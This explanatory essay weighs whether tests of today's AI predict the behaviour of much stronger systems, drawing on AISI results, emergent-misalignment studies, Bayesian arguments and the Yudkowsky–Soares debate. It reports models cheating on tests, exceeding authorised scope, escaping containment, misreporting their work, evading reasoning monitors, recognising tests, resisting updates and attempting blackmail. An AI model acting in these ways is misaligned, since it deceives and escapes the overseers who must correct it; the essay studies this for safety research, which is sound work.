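All these figures measure what an AI can do when asked, not what it would choose to do. In the same way, we cannot tell from the driver's skill which of the city's two airports the driver would choose.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how often five AI models try to cheat in cybersecurity tests. According to figures reported by The Decoder, three successive OpenAI models tried to cheat in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. The first figure comes from 475 runs, and if the other two come from about as many, the differences could easily be due to chance. Two Anthropic models tried to cheat in 9.1 and 7.8 per cent of runs. Ability had been rising quickly, but the rate of cheating showed no clear trend.

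In September 2026, AISI published a simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra had the opportunity to act outside the scope it had been given, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Extending the earlier rates would not have predicted this increase. The increase is also hard to interpret. The test counted completed actions, so Astra may have been more willing to exceed its scope, more capable of doing so, or both.

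OpenAI concluded the opposite from its own tests, in which Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be correct, because one model could respect limits more often than another in everyday programming but less often in a simulated cyberattack. Sol broke the rules in 12.6 per cent of runs in one AISI test and 6.3 per cent in the other. Each rate describes a model in a particular situation, so a forecaster needs to know both what a future AI will be like and which situations it will face.

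Some behaviour follows a predictable trend. A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated how often each test question would produce a particular harmful response if asked repeatedly. They found that the highest rate in a sample of questions rises predictably as the sample grows. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

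Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a one in ten million chance of producing a harmful response, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million questions will have a one in a thousand chance. A company that asked each of its 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful responses. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions, and their method worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

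The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions and that the model stays the same. It can help a company decide whether to release a model it has already built, but it does not predict how a more capable successor would behave.

### Do errors become more coherent?

A different study compared models of different sizes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as an AI with misaligned goals would, or by doing different things on each attempt. It divides their errors into two parts:

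error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. A model's incoherence is the share of its error due to variance. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its incoherence is zero.

The longer models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI pursues one goal more single-mindedly as it grows. The failures of advanced AI might therefore look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal.

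However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, so its incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence is 75 per cent.

To detect a stable goal, researchers would also have to compare the outcomes of an AI's actions. Yudkowsky's friend might take a different route to the airport every day, and anyone who recorded only his turns would think him very inconsistent. Researchers who classify errors would also miss an AI that behaved well throughout the tests because it was waiting for a better opportunity, since it would make no errors.

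### A result that experts did not expect

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone could not have caused it.

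Experts surveyed before publication did not expect the result. They knew a great deal about GPT-4o's abilities, but nothing in the trend of those abilities suggested that a narrow change in training would affect its behaviour so broadly. The result is not clearly bad news for alignment, because if bad behaviour can spread from code to other tasks, good behaviour might too.

Researchers have since found some ways to anticipate the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the harmful training and used it to partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Some of the information needed to predict the effect was therefore available before the training, but nobody knew to look for it until Betley and colleagues had found the effect.

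### Abrupt and smooth change

In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Uranium, for example, sustains a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Similarly, OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3 to predict text, but GPT-3 was far better at learning a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

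An abrupt change can have a smooth cause. In a lump of uranium, each atom that splits causes, on average, a certain number of others to split. After 500 rounds, a reaction that started with a million atoms splitting has shrunk to about 40 per round if that number is 0.98, but grown to about 20 billion if it is 1.02. A physicist who knew the theory could predict this change by watching the number approach 1, but someone who had only measured the heat from small lumps could not.

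The way people score a test can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time. It will get the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90 per cent per digit this rises to 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent to 82 per cent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in AI ability disappear when researchers use a more gradual score.

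This makes jumps easier to predict, but no less important. If an AI had to complete ten difficult steps in a row to escape its makers' control, people would care about the chance that it completed all ten. Tracking its success on single steps would give forecasters some warning, while counting only complete escapes would give them almost none. We can predict both the uranium and the ten-digit answer because we know which quantity to track and how it affects the outcome, but nobody yet knows either of these things for an AI's goals.

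Steinhardt concluded that present AI systems are not enough to reason from when predicting future ones. He suggested using humans as a second reference case, or "anchor", since future AI may gain abilities that people already have. But humans differ from AI in their bodies, their history and how they learn, so he proposed thought experiments as a third anchor. For example, we can ask what an ideal optimiser, a system extremely good at achieving its goals, would do in a given situation. If its goals differed from the intended ones, it might scheme during training to protect its own.

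A thought experiment can draw attention to a possibility that no existing system has displayed. It cannot show how often that possibility would occur, because someone has to choose the imaginary agent's goals and abilities. The ideal optimiser schemes partly because it was imagined with goals that it wants to protect. Whether real training would produce such an AI is one of the main points in dispute, as the argument over counting showed.

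Steinhardt also argued against relying too heavily on thought experiments. In an essay in the same series, he wrote that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across changes in kind, if people think carefully about which finding to generalise. For example, researchers discovered in 2013 that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake one object for another. Networks have since become much larger and learned to do many new things, but they can still be fooled in this way.

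A forecaster in 2013 would have learned very little about AI in 2026 by extrapolating test scores, but would have been right to expect this weakness to persist through an enormous increase in scale. However, none of the networks in which researchers found the weakness could have overpowered humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares separate "before" from "after" by whether AI has that ability.

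## Does evidence from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed" (quoted by Barnett and colleagues).

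This argument rests on two claims: that nobody can correct a failure after the gap, and that success before the gap is weak evidence about what happens after it. The case for alarm needs both, but either could be true without the other. A skydiver whose parachutes fail doesn't get another jump, but she has excellent evidence that they will open, because people have made millions of jumps with similar equipment. A comedian who has only made his friends laugh knows little about how a theatre audience will react, but if he fails he can try again next week.

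### Failures that nobody can correct

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI that resisted changes to its goals would put its makers in a similar position, because the fault itself would stop them from fixing it.

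In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a reader asked whether any threat of extinction allows more than one try. Another reader gave the example of an asteroid, which sets a deadline but allows several tries if there is time to send a spacecraft, see whether it deflected the asteroid and send a second one. A shield close to Earth allows only one try, because nobody can see how well it works until the asteroid arrives. Building a superintelligence is like relying on the shield if a misaligned one would stop people from building another.

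Few of the critics quoted in that discussion deny this. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks object that the phrase "first critical try" downplays how much people can learn from earlier tries. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said people would learn nothing, and that the question is whether they will learn enough.

Having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky compares superintelligence to the German invasion of France in 1940, which France had no second chance to repel. But as one reader pointed out, Germany had only one try too, and its plan worked. How likely people are to succeed on the first try depends on how much they know beforehand, and therefore on how well evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

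### What a clean record is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new AI is aligned and a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned but will try to behave well while it is weak. Months of testing then find no bad behaviour. An aligned AI would certainly pass these tests. If a misaligned one would pass with probability 0.9, then out of 100 such AIs, 80 aligned ones and 18 misaligned ones would pass. The chance that this AI is misaligned is now 18 in 98, or about 18 per cent, which is barely lower than before the tests. If a misaligned AI would pass with a probability of only 0.3, the chance falls to 6 in 86, or about 7 per cent.

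The table also shows what happens if the AI passes five separate rounds of tests, each with a new chance to slip up.

| Probability that a misaligned AI passes one round | Chance that it is misaligned after one clean round (per cent) | After five clean rounds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes that a misaligned AI's chance of passing each round doesn't depend on whether it passed the earlier ones. If whatever gets it through the first round also gets it through the other four, five clean rounds provide no more evidence than one. This is why people can disagree about whether the same millions of harmless conversations are strong or weak evidence.

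Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to put the probability near 1. In online material reproduced in *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who wants to make a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople could still beat Bob up or remove him from the job, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky likewise argues that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he is safe with a billion. A thief who could see that ten dollars wasn't worth stealing would pass that test without any talent for deception.

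In the discussion of *A Non-Review*, an alignment researcher argued that successive AI systems will take on more responsibility, doing the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and that one may eventually run a town. Disaster would come without warning only if all of these systems hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought this very unlikely and expected a series of increasingly large failures, although people might explain them away.

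Marks similarly suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. An experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024 provides some evidence for this. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it kept them secret and worked out when to lie to its evaluators, but its calculations were incompetent. A misaligned AI might also act early if it expects its makers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, because even a 10 per cent chance of success now may be better than no chance later.

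MIRI agrees that the first deceptive AI systems will be clumsy, but thinks this will lead people to conclude too soon that AI deception is harmless. Clumsiness also lowers the disputed probability that a deceptive system passes its tests only for systems that are clumsy. If that probability is 0.3 for this year's model and 0.9 for one built five years later, a clean record will be much weaker evidence that the later model is honest. Early tests are therefore the most informative. If people had thoroughly tested every model from the clumsy period and never caught one deceiving anybody, that would be strong evidence that training rarely produces deceivers, but they have caught several.

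Yudkowsky and Soares would also discount a clean record from an AI that wasn't deceiving anyone, because its mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent. If it designs its own successors, they may work differently from anything researchers have studied. Yudkowsky compares this to a Greek city choosing its dictator by watching how a boy behaves, since the boy may be sincere and still grow up to be a tyrant.

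Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is a deceiver, a 20 per cent chance that it is sincere now but will go wrong later, and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay aligned. An AI that is sincere now is certain to have a clean record, because it has nothing to hide. If a deceiver has a 30 per cent chance of keeping a clean record, then seeing one lowers the chance that the AI is a deceiver to 7 per cent, but raises the chance that it will go wrong later to 23 per cent. The total chance of trouble falls only from 40 to 30 per cent. Companies that test each new model can catch some sincere AIs going wrong, but only if this happens before the gap.

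### Growth in small steps

Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period instead of a sharp gap, and they use Microsoft as an example of intermediate power. Nobody could easily shut the company down or control it like a simple tool, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. AI systems at a similar stage could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. If scientists used genetic engineering to make each generation of humans cleverer, they would eventually produce people who could defeat everyone else, but they would have many chances to adjust the process first.

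Microsoft is a good example of intermediate power, but its staff have ordinary human motives and live under the same laws as everyone else. Large companies can also look better in tests than they are. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. The deception came out in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. This case supports both sides, because the cars passed their official tests for years, but the deception was discovered on the road and regulators stopped it.

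Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is the improvement in OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The models became much more controllable and better at following instructions because OpenAI released them, observed their problems and fixed those problems in later versions, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. This is good evidence that repeated correction works on faults that users notice. However, part of the improvement reflects greater ability, since GPT-1 could barely follow instructions. The faults also did not include any that a model had reason to hide until it was stronger.

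Kraus also asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between weaker and stronger systems. He guesses that they have in mind a threshold of intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, beyond which a system can suddenly do far more. Without such a jump, he says, making AI safe step by step could continue to work.

Yudkowsky replies that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." However gradually AI improves, there will be a first system whose failure would be final, and nobody will have tested a safety method on such a system. His example is NASA's Mars Observer, launched in 1992. Its engineers had learned from earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant laws of physics, but they lost contact with it three days before it was due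 to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle how different the first dangerous system will be from the last safe one. If growth is gradual, the step between them might be no larger than any of the twenty before it. One of Yudkowsky's critics observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is true, but a hairdryer made for America's 120 volts may burn out on Australia's 230. An electrician can predict this without plugging the hairdryer in, because she knows which differences between the two countries matter.

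An important difference between weaker AI systems and much stronger ones is that the stronger ones would succeed if they betrayed people. This wouldn't affect an AI with no wish to betray anyone, but it could sharply change the behaviour of one that had been waiting for the chance. Small increases in ability therefore don't guarantee small changes in behaviour. One answer from alignment researchers is that a tendency to act covertly would itself grow or shrink gradually from one model to the next, so people would see it well before any model was strong enough to win. This is plausible if each model's willingness to misbehave shows in what it does, but less so if that willingness depends on whether misbehaving would work.

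There is also more than one dangerous step. A reader of *Irretrievability* suggested that humanity might face a series of one-shot problems, each with difficulties that the earlier ones didn't have. Gradual growth divides the change into smaller but more numerous steps. As with a risk that recurs every year, the total risk stays low only if the risk per step falls quickly enough, which could happen if each aligned generation helps to align the next.

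Finally, gradual growth helps only if people have time to respond. In 1940, French commanders expected the German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, which would have given them time to move their own troops. The Germans came through faster, and although their battalions crossed the border one after another, France couldn't rebuild its defences between them. Whether AI companies would do better depends on how long they spend with each generation of systems before they build the next.

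### Evidence from 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems acting as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Kraus had argued that the best reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up research on aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that seeing problems isn't the same as fixing them, and that an AI able to find the solution by itself would be too dangerous to trust. The study is evidence against their first point, at least for today's failures. But people can tell that they have mitigated a failure only if they can detect it, so success on ten known failures is weak evidence about any that stay hidden until AI is much stronger.

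OpenAI's Astra models offer more direct evidence on whether alignment carries over from one model to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model given a hard or impossible task attacks targets without permission. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model.

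In late September, less than four weeks after releasing the previous version, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible reason. The model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

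OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems in the meantime, and had only recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from accounts of its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

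Supporters of gradual correction can point out that ordinary tests found GPT-6.1's faults before the public could use it, that OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of them, and that a better version followed within two months. This is the process Barnett and colleagues describe, and the faults were of a kind that can be seen before superintelligence exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can point out that good behaviour did not last through a single update. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result on one test would have been a poor basis for predicting that its successor would stay within its authorised scope. They would also expect the trade-off with persistence, since they argue that the qualities that make an AI good at finishing difficult tasks also make it harder to restrain.

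The GPT-6.1 episode suggests that current models often fail to keep a clean record, which supports using a low figure in the Bayesian calculation. But the episode includes only the faults that testers found, and we can't work out from those how many they missed.

Signs that models recognise tests are a concern for the same calculation. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being evaluated had raised concerns that it might be behaving well in order to pass. A model that recognises a test might have behaved well anyway. But if misaligned models recognise more of their tests, they are more likely to have clean records, so a clean record is weaker evidence that a model is aligned. A company could then report better results every year while learning less from them about its models.

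### Better evidence that results carry over

Researchers can partly measure the disputed probability by training some models to have hidden bad aims, as Anthropic did in a 2024 experiment. They can then mix these models with ordinary ones and ask testers to find them. If the testers catch 14 out of 20, a misaligned model of that kind has about a 0.3 chance of a clean record. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether the testers were keeping up. The main weakness is that a model trained to deceive may be easier or harder to catch than one that becomes deceptive by accident.

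A safety method would also be more credible if it worked on several generations of models and its developers had predicted the results beforehand. Suppose each forecast about the next model has a 0.9 chance of coming true if the method carries over and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. Four correct forecasts in a row then give a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10, in favour of the method carrying over. If engineers adjust the method for each new model until it passes, they will probably report success whether or not it carries over, and the ratio will be close to 1. Much of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 came from this kind of adjustment, so it is only modest evidence that a fixed method would work on an untested model.

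OpenAI has begun to make some predictions before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating how the company's staff use the model for programming. People can compare these forecasts with what happens after release. Forecasting the next model's behaviour would be a harder test, and predicting how behaviour changes as a model gets more freedom and has more to gain from misusing it would be harder still. If a method's success rate stayed the same as those opportunities grew, Bob's mock town would be less of a worry, although nobody could safely extrapolate from those results to a model with a real chance of taking over.

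In the discussion of *A Non-Review*, the alignment researcher asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One pessimist asked for near-zero failure rates on tasks within a model's abilities, including never lying in its written reasoning and never deleting a user's whole codebase. They would also have accepted a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works internally. Either would have made the optimists' plans seem more plausible, but probably wouldn't have changed this person's overall view. Another pessimist warned against aiming for zero, because researchers may mistake a falling failure rate for progress on the underlying problem.

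A complete explanation of GPT-2 Small would be useful even though the model is harmless, because it would help with the part of the problem that testing can't solve. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have strong predictive theories. Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land anything on Mars. Nobody had tested the lander there, but its engineers could rely on laws of motion that physicists had been checking for three centuries.

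## Must a theory about future AI make predictions that can be checked now?

Nobody has checked a theory of superintelligence the way physicists have checked the laws of motion, and people disagree about whether to trust such a theory before it has been checked that way. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a written conversation in September 2021. Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory Yudkowsky relied on, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of support to ask for.

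### Expected utility theory

The theory describes how an agent chooses when it is unsure what will happen. The agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose someone values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a dry walk with one at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the total for leaving the umbrella at home is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than the 8 for taking it, so they should take it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the total for leaving it is 9, so they should leave it.

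An agent whose preferences don't fit the theory can face a certain loss. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny each time to swap her fruit for the one she prefers. After three swaps she has the fruit she started with and three pence less.

Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve many new problems to weigh outcomes in roughly this way. If it pursued the wrong outcomes, people who tried to stop it would be obstacles. He told Ngo that his prediction of catastrophe needed no assumptions more exotic than these.

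When Ngo asked for predictions that had come true, Yudkowsky answered that most of the theory's predictions are things everybody already knew. For example, people want some things more than others, and they try to get what they want in the ways they think most likely to work. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, she looks for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. He said no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, but nobody is impressed, because they knew it before hearing of the theory.

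Yudkowsky thought that a theory could earn trust through its depth and breadth instead of through predictions that can be checked now. A very simple pattern can hold in cases that look nothing like those where people first noticed it. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same kind of brain later took people to the moon. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence for his theory than any success in economics.

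Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But people have often been badly wrong about how well an elegant theory fits the facts, and he thought testing new predictions was about the only reliable protection. He also expected a deep theory to have surprising applications, as the theory of evolution has had. He found it strange that a theory could have such strong implications for AI that nobody has built, yet give no new insight into anything people can check.

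Under Bayes' rule, an observation counts equally whether it comes before or after the theory. But once we know what happened, it is hard to judge how probable the theory made it. A theory flexible enough to fit any of ten outcomes can give each only about a 10 per cent chance, yet after one occurs, its supporters may explain it so well that it seems to have been inevitable. Predicting in advance protects against this mistake, so Ngo's request was reasonable even though old evidence counts.

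Yudkowsky pointed out that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. Anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the small number of examples made it a more serious problem that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them.

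Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction. If engineers train a large network until it solves many new problems, it will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them, then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

He did not claim the certainty of physics. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would be over. Without a theory that had made detailed and correct advance predictions, he would say "it sure looks like X" and stay alert for a miracle. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should still try to work out which way is north but should not walk as confidently as someone with a map. Four years later, he and Soares illustrated their "easy call" with an example from thermodynamics, an ice cube melting in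 hot water. By the standard he set in 2021, their prediction about AI deserves less confidence than the prediction that the ice will melt.

### A prediction about bacteria

In the comments on the dialogue, one reader offered a new prediction from the theory. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids and fats for its membrane, and it can often turn one substance into another and back again. It shouldn't do both at once, because that would waste energy. The reader generalised this to the whole cell and predicted that, at any moment, we should be able to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

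Suppose turning A into B uses up some energy, e, while turning B into A uses none. If the cell runs both reactions, the values must satisfy

v(A) + v(e) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these imply that v(e) is zero or less, so energy would be worthless to the cell. If energy is valuable, the cell should not run both reactions. The same reasoning rules out a wasteful loop through twenty substances, which would be much harder to spot by common sense.

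The reader had not seen any experiments on this, so for him it was an advance prediction. He expected some exceptions, for example where cells burn energy to send signals quickly, but he predicted that biologists who investigated an exception would find that the cell was getting something useful for its energy. He said that if they found nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

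Another reader worried that this left too much room for excuses. However, scientists often treat exceptions to good theories in this way. Newborn babies have a kind of fat that burns fuel without storing the energy in a form their cells can use. This looks like waste, but it keeps them warm. Looking for a hidden benefit is reasonable as long as people eventually admit when they haven't found one.

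A successful prediction about bacteria would still give little support to the prediction about AI. Evolutionary biologists would expect much the same result without expected utility theory, since wasteful bacteria leave fewer descendants. The theory also does not specify an agent's utilities, so an AI that wanted people to flourish could fit it as well as one that wanted to cover the Earth in factories. Even perfect confirmation would support only the premise that capable AIs pursue outcomes efficiently.

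In the same comments, Ngo explained that he wanted advance predictions mainly to distinguish precise concepts from evocative metaphors. For example, money flows and markets can be turbulent, but he thought nobody should trust an economic forecast just because it resembles fluid physics. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was confusing a mathematical tool with an empirical theory. He said it would have been odd to ask Newton to show that calculus was powerful, and that the proper question was how Newton knew the planets moved as his equations described. By analogy, he argued, people should ask how we know that AIs will resemble the agents in the theory.

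This is a better question, but it makes testing more relevant, because researchers can check how closely existing AI systems resemble those agents. Ngo also distinguished what Yudkowsky should believe from what outsiders should believe. A person may have good intuitions that he can't put into words, but people who don't share them need some evidence that the intuitions are accurate.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

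In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, Matthew Barnett argued that anyone whose understanding of AI supports sweeping and confident claims should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the catastrophe. Barnett and two colleagues put the objection more carefully in 2025. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about what present training methods do to an AI's motives, so it should imply something testable now, even without a superintelligence. If it doesn't, they said, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They added that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and explained both only afterwards.

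Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 project, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, which can be tested against each other if they predict different things. If they predict the same things until some date, nothing that happens before then can favour either. He argued that this is no reason to prefer the optimistic theory, which is just as untestable until then.

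One analogy used in the debate is a dog in a burning house. Some people expect the dog to die, and others expect the fire to go out. Watching whether the fire grows tests which of them is right. It doesn't test the first group against people who expect the fire to grow but somehow spare the dog, at least until the fire reaches him. Similarly, people who long ago predicted both powerful AI and catastrophe could have been proved wrong about powerful AI. Progress since then favours their view over the view that powerful AI was centuries away, but not over the view that it would turn out well.

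Kokotajlo is right that being unfalsifiable doesn't make a theory false. But his reply also limits how confident the pessimists can be. If the two theories predict the same observations up to now, those observations have a likelihood ratio of 1, and recent AI is no reason to become more pessimistic.

One participant objected that competing theories aren't always equally falsifiable. A theory that the sky is green rules out many observations, all of which are compatible with a theory that it could be any colour. Theories that assign probabilities can differ in the same way. If one theory spreads its probability evenly over ten outcomes and another gives 50 per cent to the one that happens, the evidence favours the second by five to one. Some critics say the evidence has favoured them over the pessimists in this way, because they use one theory for both present and future AI and it constantly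 makes detailed predictions.

In an earlier exchange, a pessimist replied that he expected AI to look great until it became dangerous, so his short-term predictions were probably the same as his critic's. Another reader compared the pessimists' theory to a theory of the board game Go, which makes no predictions about chess, so a chess game can't count against it. Both replies are legitimate. A forecaster can use one theory for the next two years and another for what comes after superintelligence, but then AI's behaviour in the near term, good or bad, can't count for or against his long-term theory.

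### Evidence that could have gone the other way

This follows from a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Let H be a theory and E something that researchers may or may not observe. Either E happens or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

= P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) means the credence in H after observing E. Today's credence is therefore a weighted average of the two credences that someone might have tomorrow. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it.

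Suppose someone is 40 per cent sure that AIs have alien drives. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the next model will do something shocking in its tests, and seeing that would raise her credence to 55 per cent. If the model behaves well, her credence must fall to 35 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.40. She is justified in raising her credence after bad behaviour only if she would lower it after good behaviour.

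The rise and the fall in her credence don't have to be the same size. If the shocking event had only a 1 per cent chance and would raise her credence to 90 per cent, then not seeing it should lower her credence only to about 39.5 per cent. A pessimist can therefore treat one bad episode as strong evidence and good behaviour on an ordinary day as very weak evidence. But the evidence from many ordinary days can add up, unless they all repeat the same test.

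One participant in the 2024 discussion applied the rule to MIRI, whose researchers seemed to him to have become more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, he argued, other observations would have made them less confident, so their theory had been testable all along. He was puzzled that people who agreed with MIRI often denied this.

One answer is that belief can change without any new observation. A mathematician may not know on Monday whether a theorem is true, then prove it on Tuesday without observing anything new. Similarly, someone who finds a flaw in a plan for aligning superintelligence can reasonably become more pessimistic without testing an AI. Another commenter added that some dangerous strategies may be too difficult for present models, so people can work out how these strategies would succeed before any system can try them.

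This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only experiments count. But thinking, like an experiment, can raise or lower confidence. The mathematician can't know whether checking a proof will make her more confident until she does it. And a person who looks for flaws only in hopeful plans will probably grow more pessimistic, even if the arguments for pessimism are just as flawed.

One pessimist said he had changed his mind largely by watching other people reason badly about alignment and fail to learn from plans that hadn't worked. He predicted from these observations about researchers that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. This prediction can turn out false, but it doesn't distinguish his view from that of Barnett and colleagues, who think companies can make AI safer without such a theory.

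Harms, the MIRI researcher, also distinguished a lack of support for a theory from evidence against it. If someone had defended a wild idea about the planets with a bad argument before telescopes existed, the bad argument would not have been a reason to think the idea false. Listeners should have gone back to what they believed before. Missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory implies that we should have found some by now. For example, a theory that every AI as capable as Claude would be an obvious sociopath has already failed.

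### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems as evidence. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website, they list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- an early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, hid its abilities and left itself secret notes;
- in an imaginary scenario that Anthropic wrote, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than undergo an update;
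- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it would apologise and then cheat again where it was harder to spot;
- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update;
- chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what we would see if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues think all six are distinctly human and prefer a "human drives" theory.

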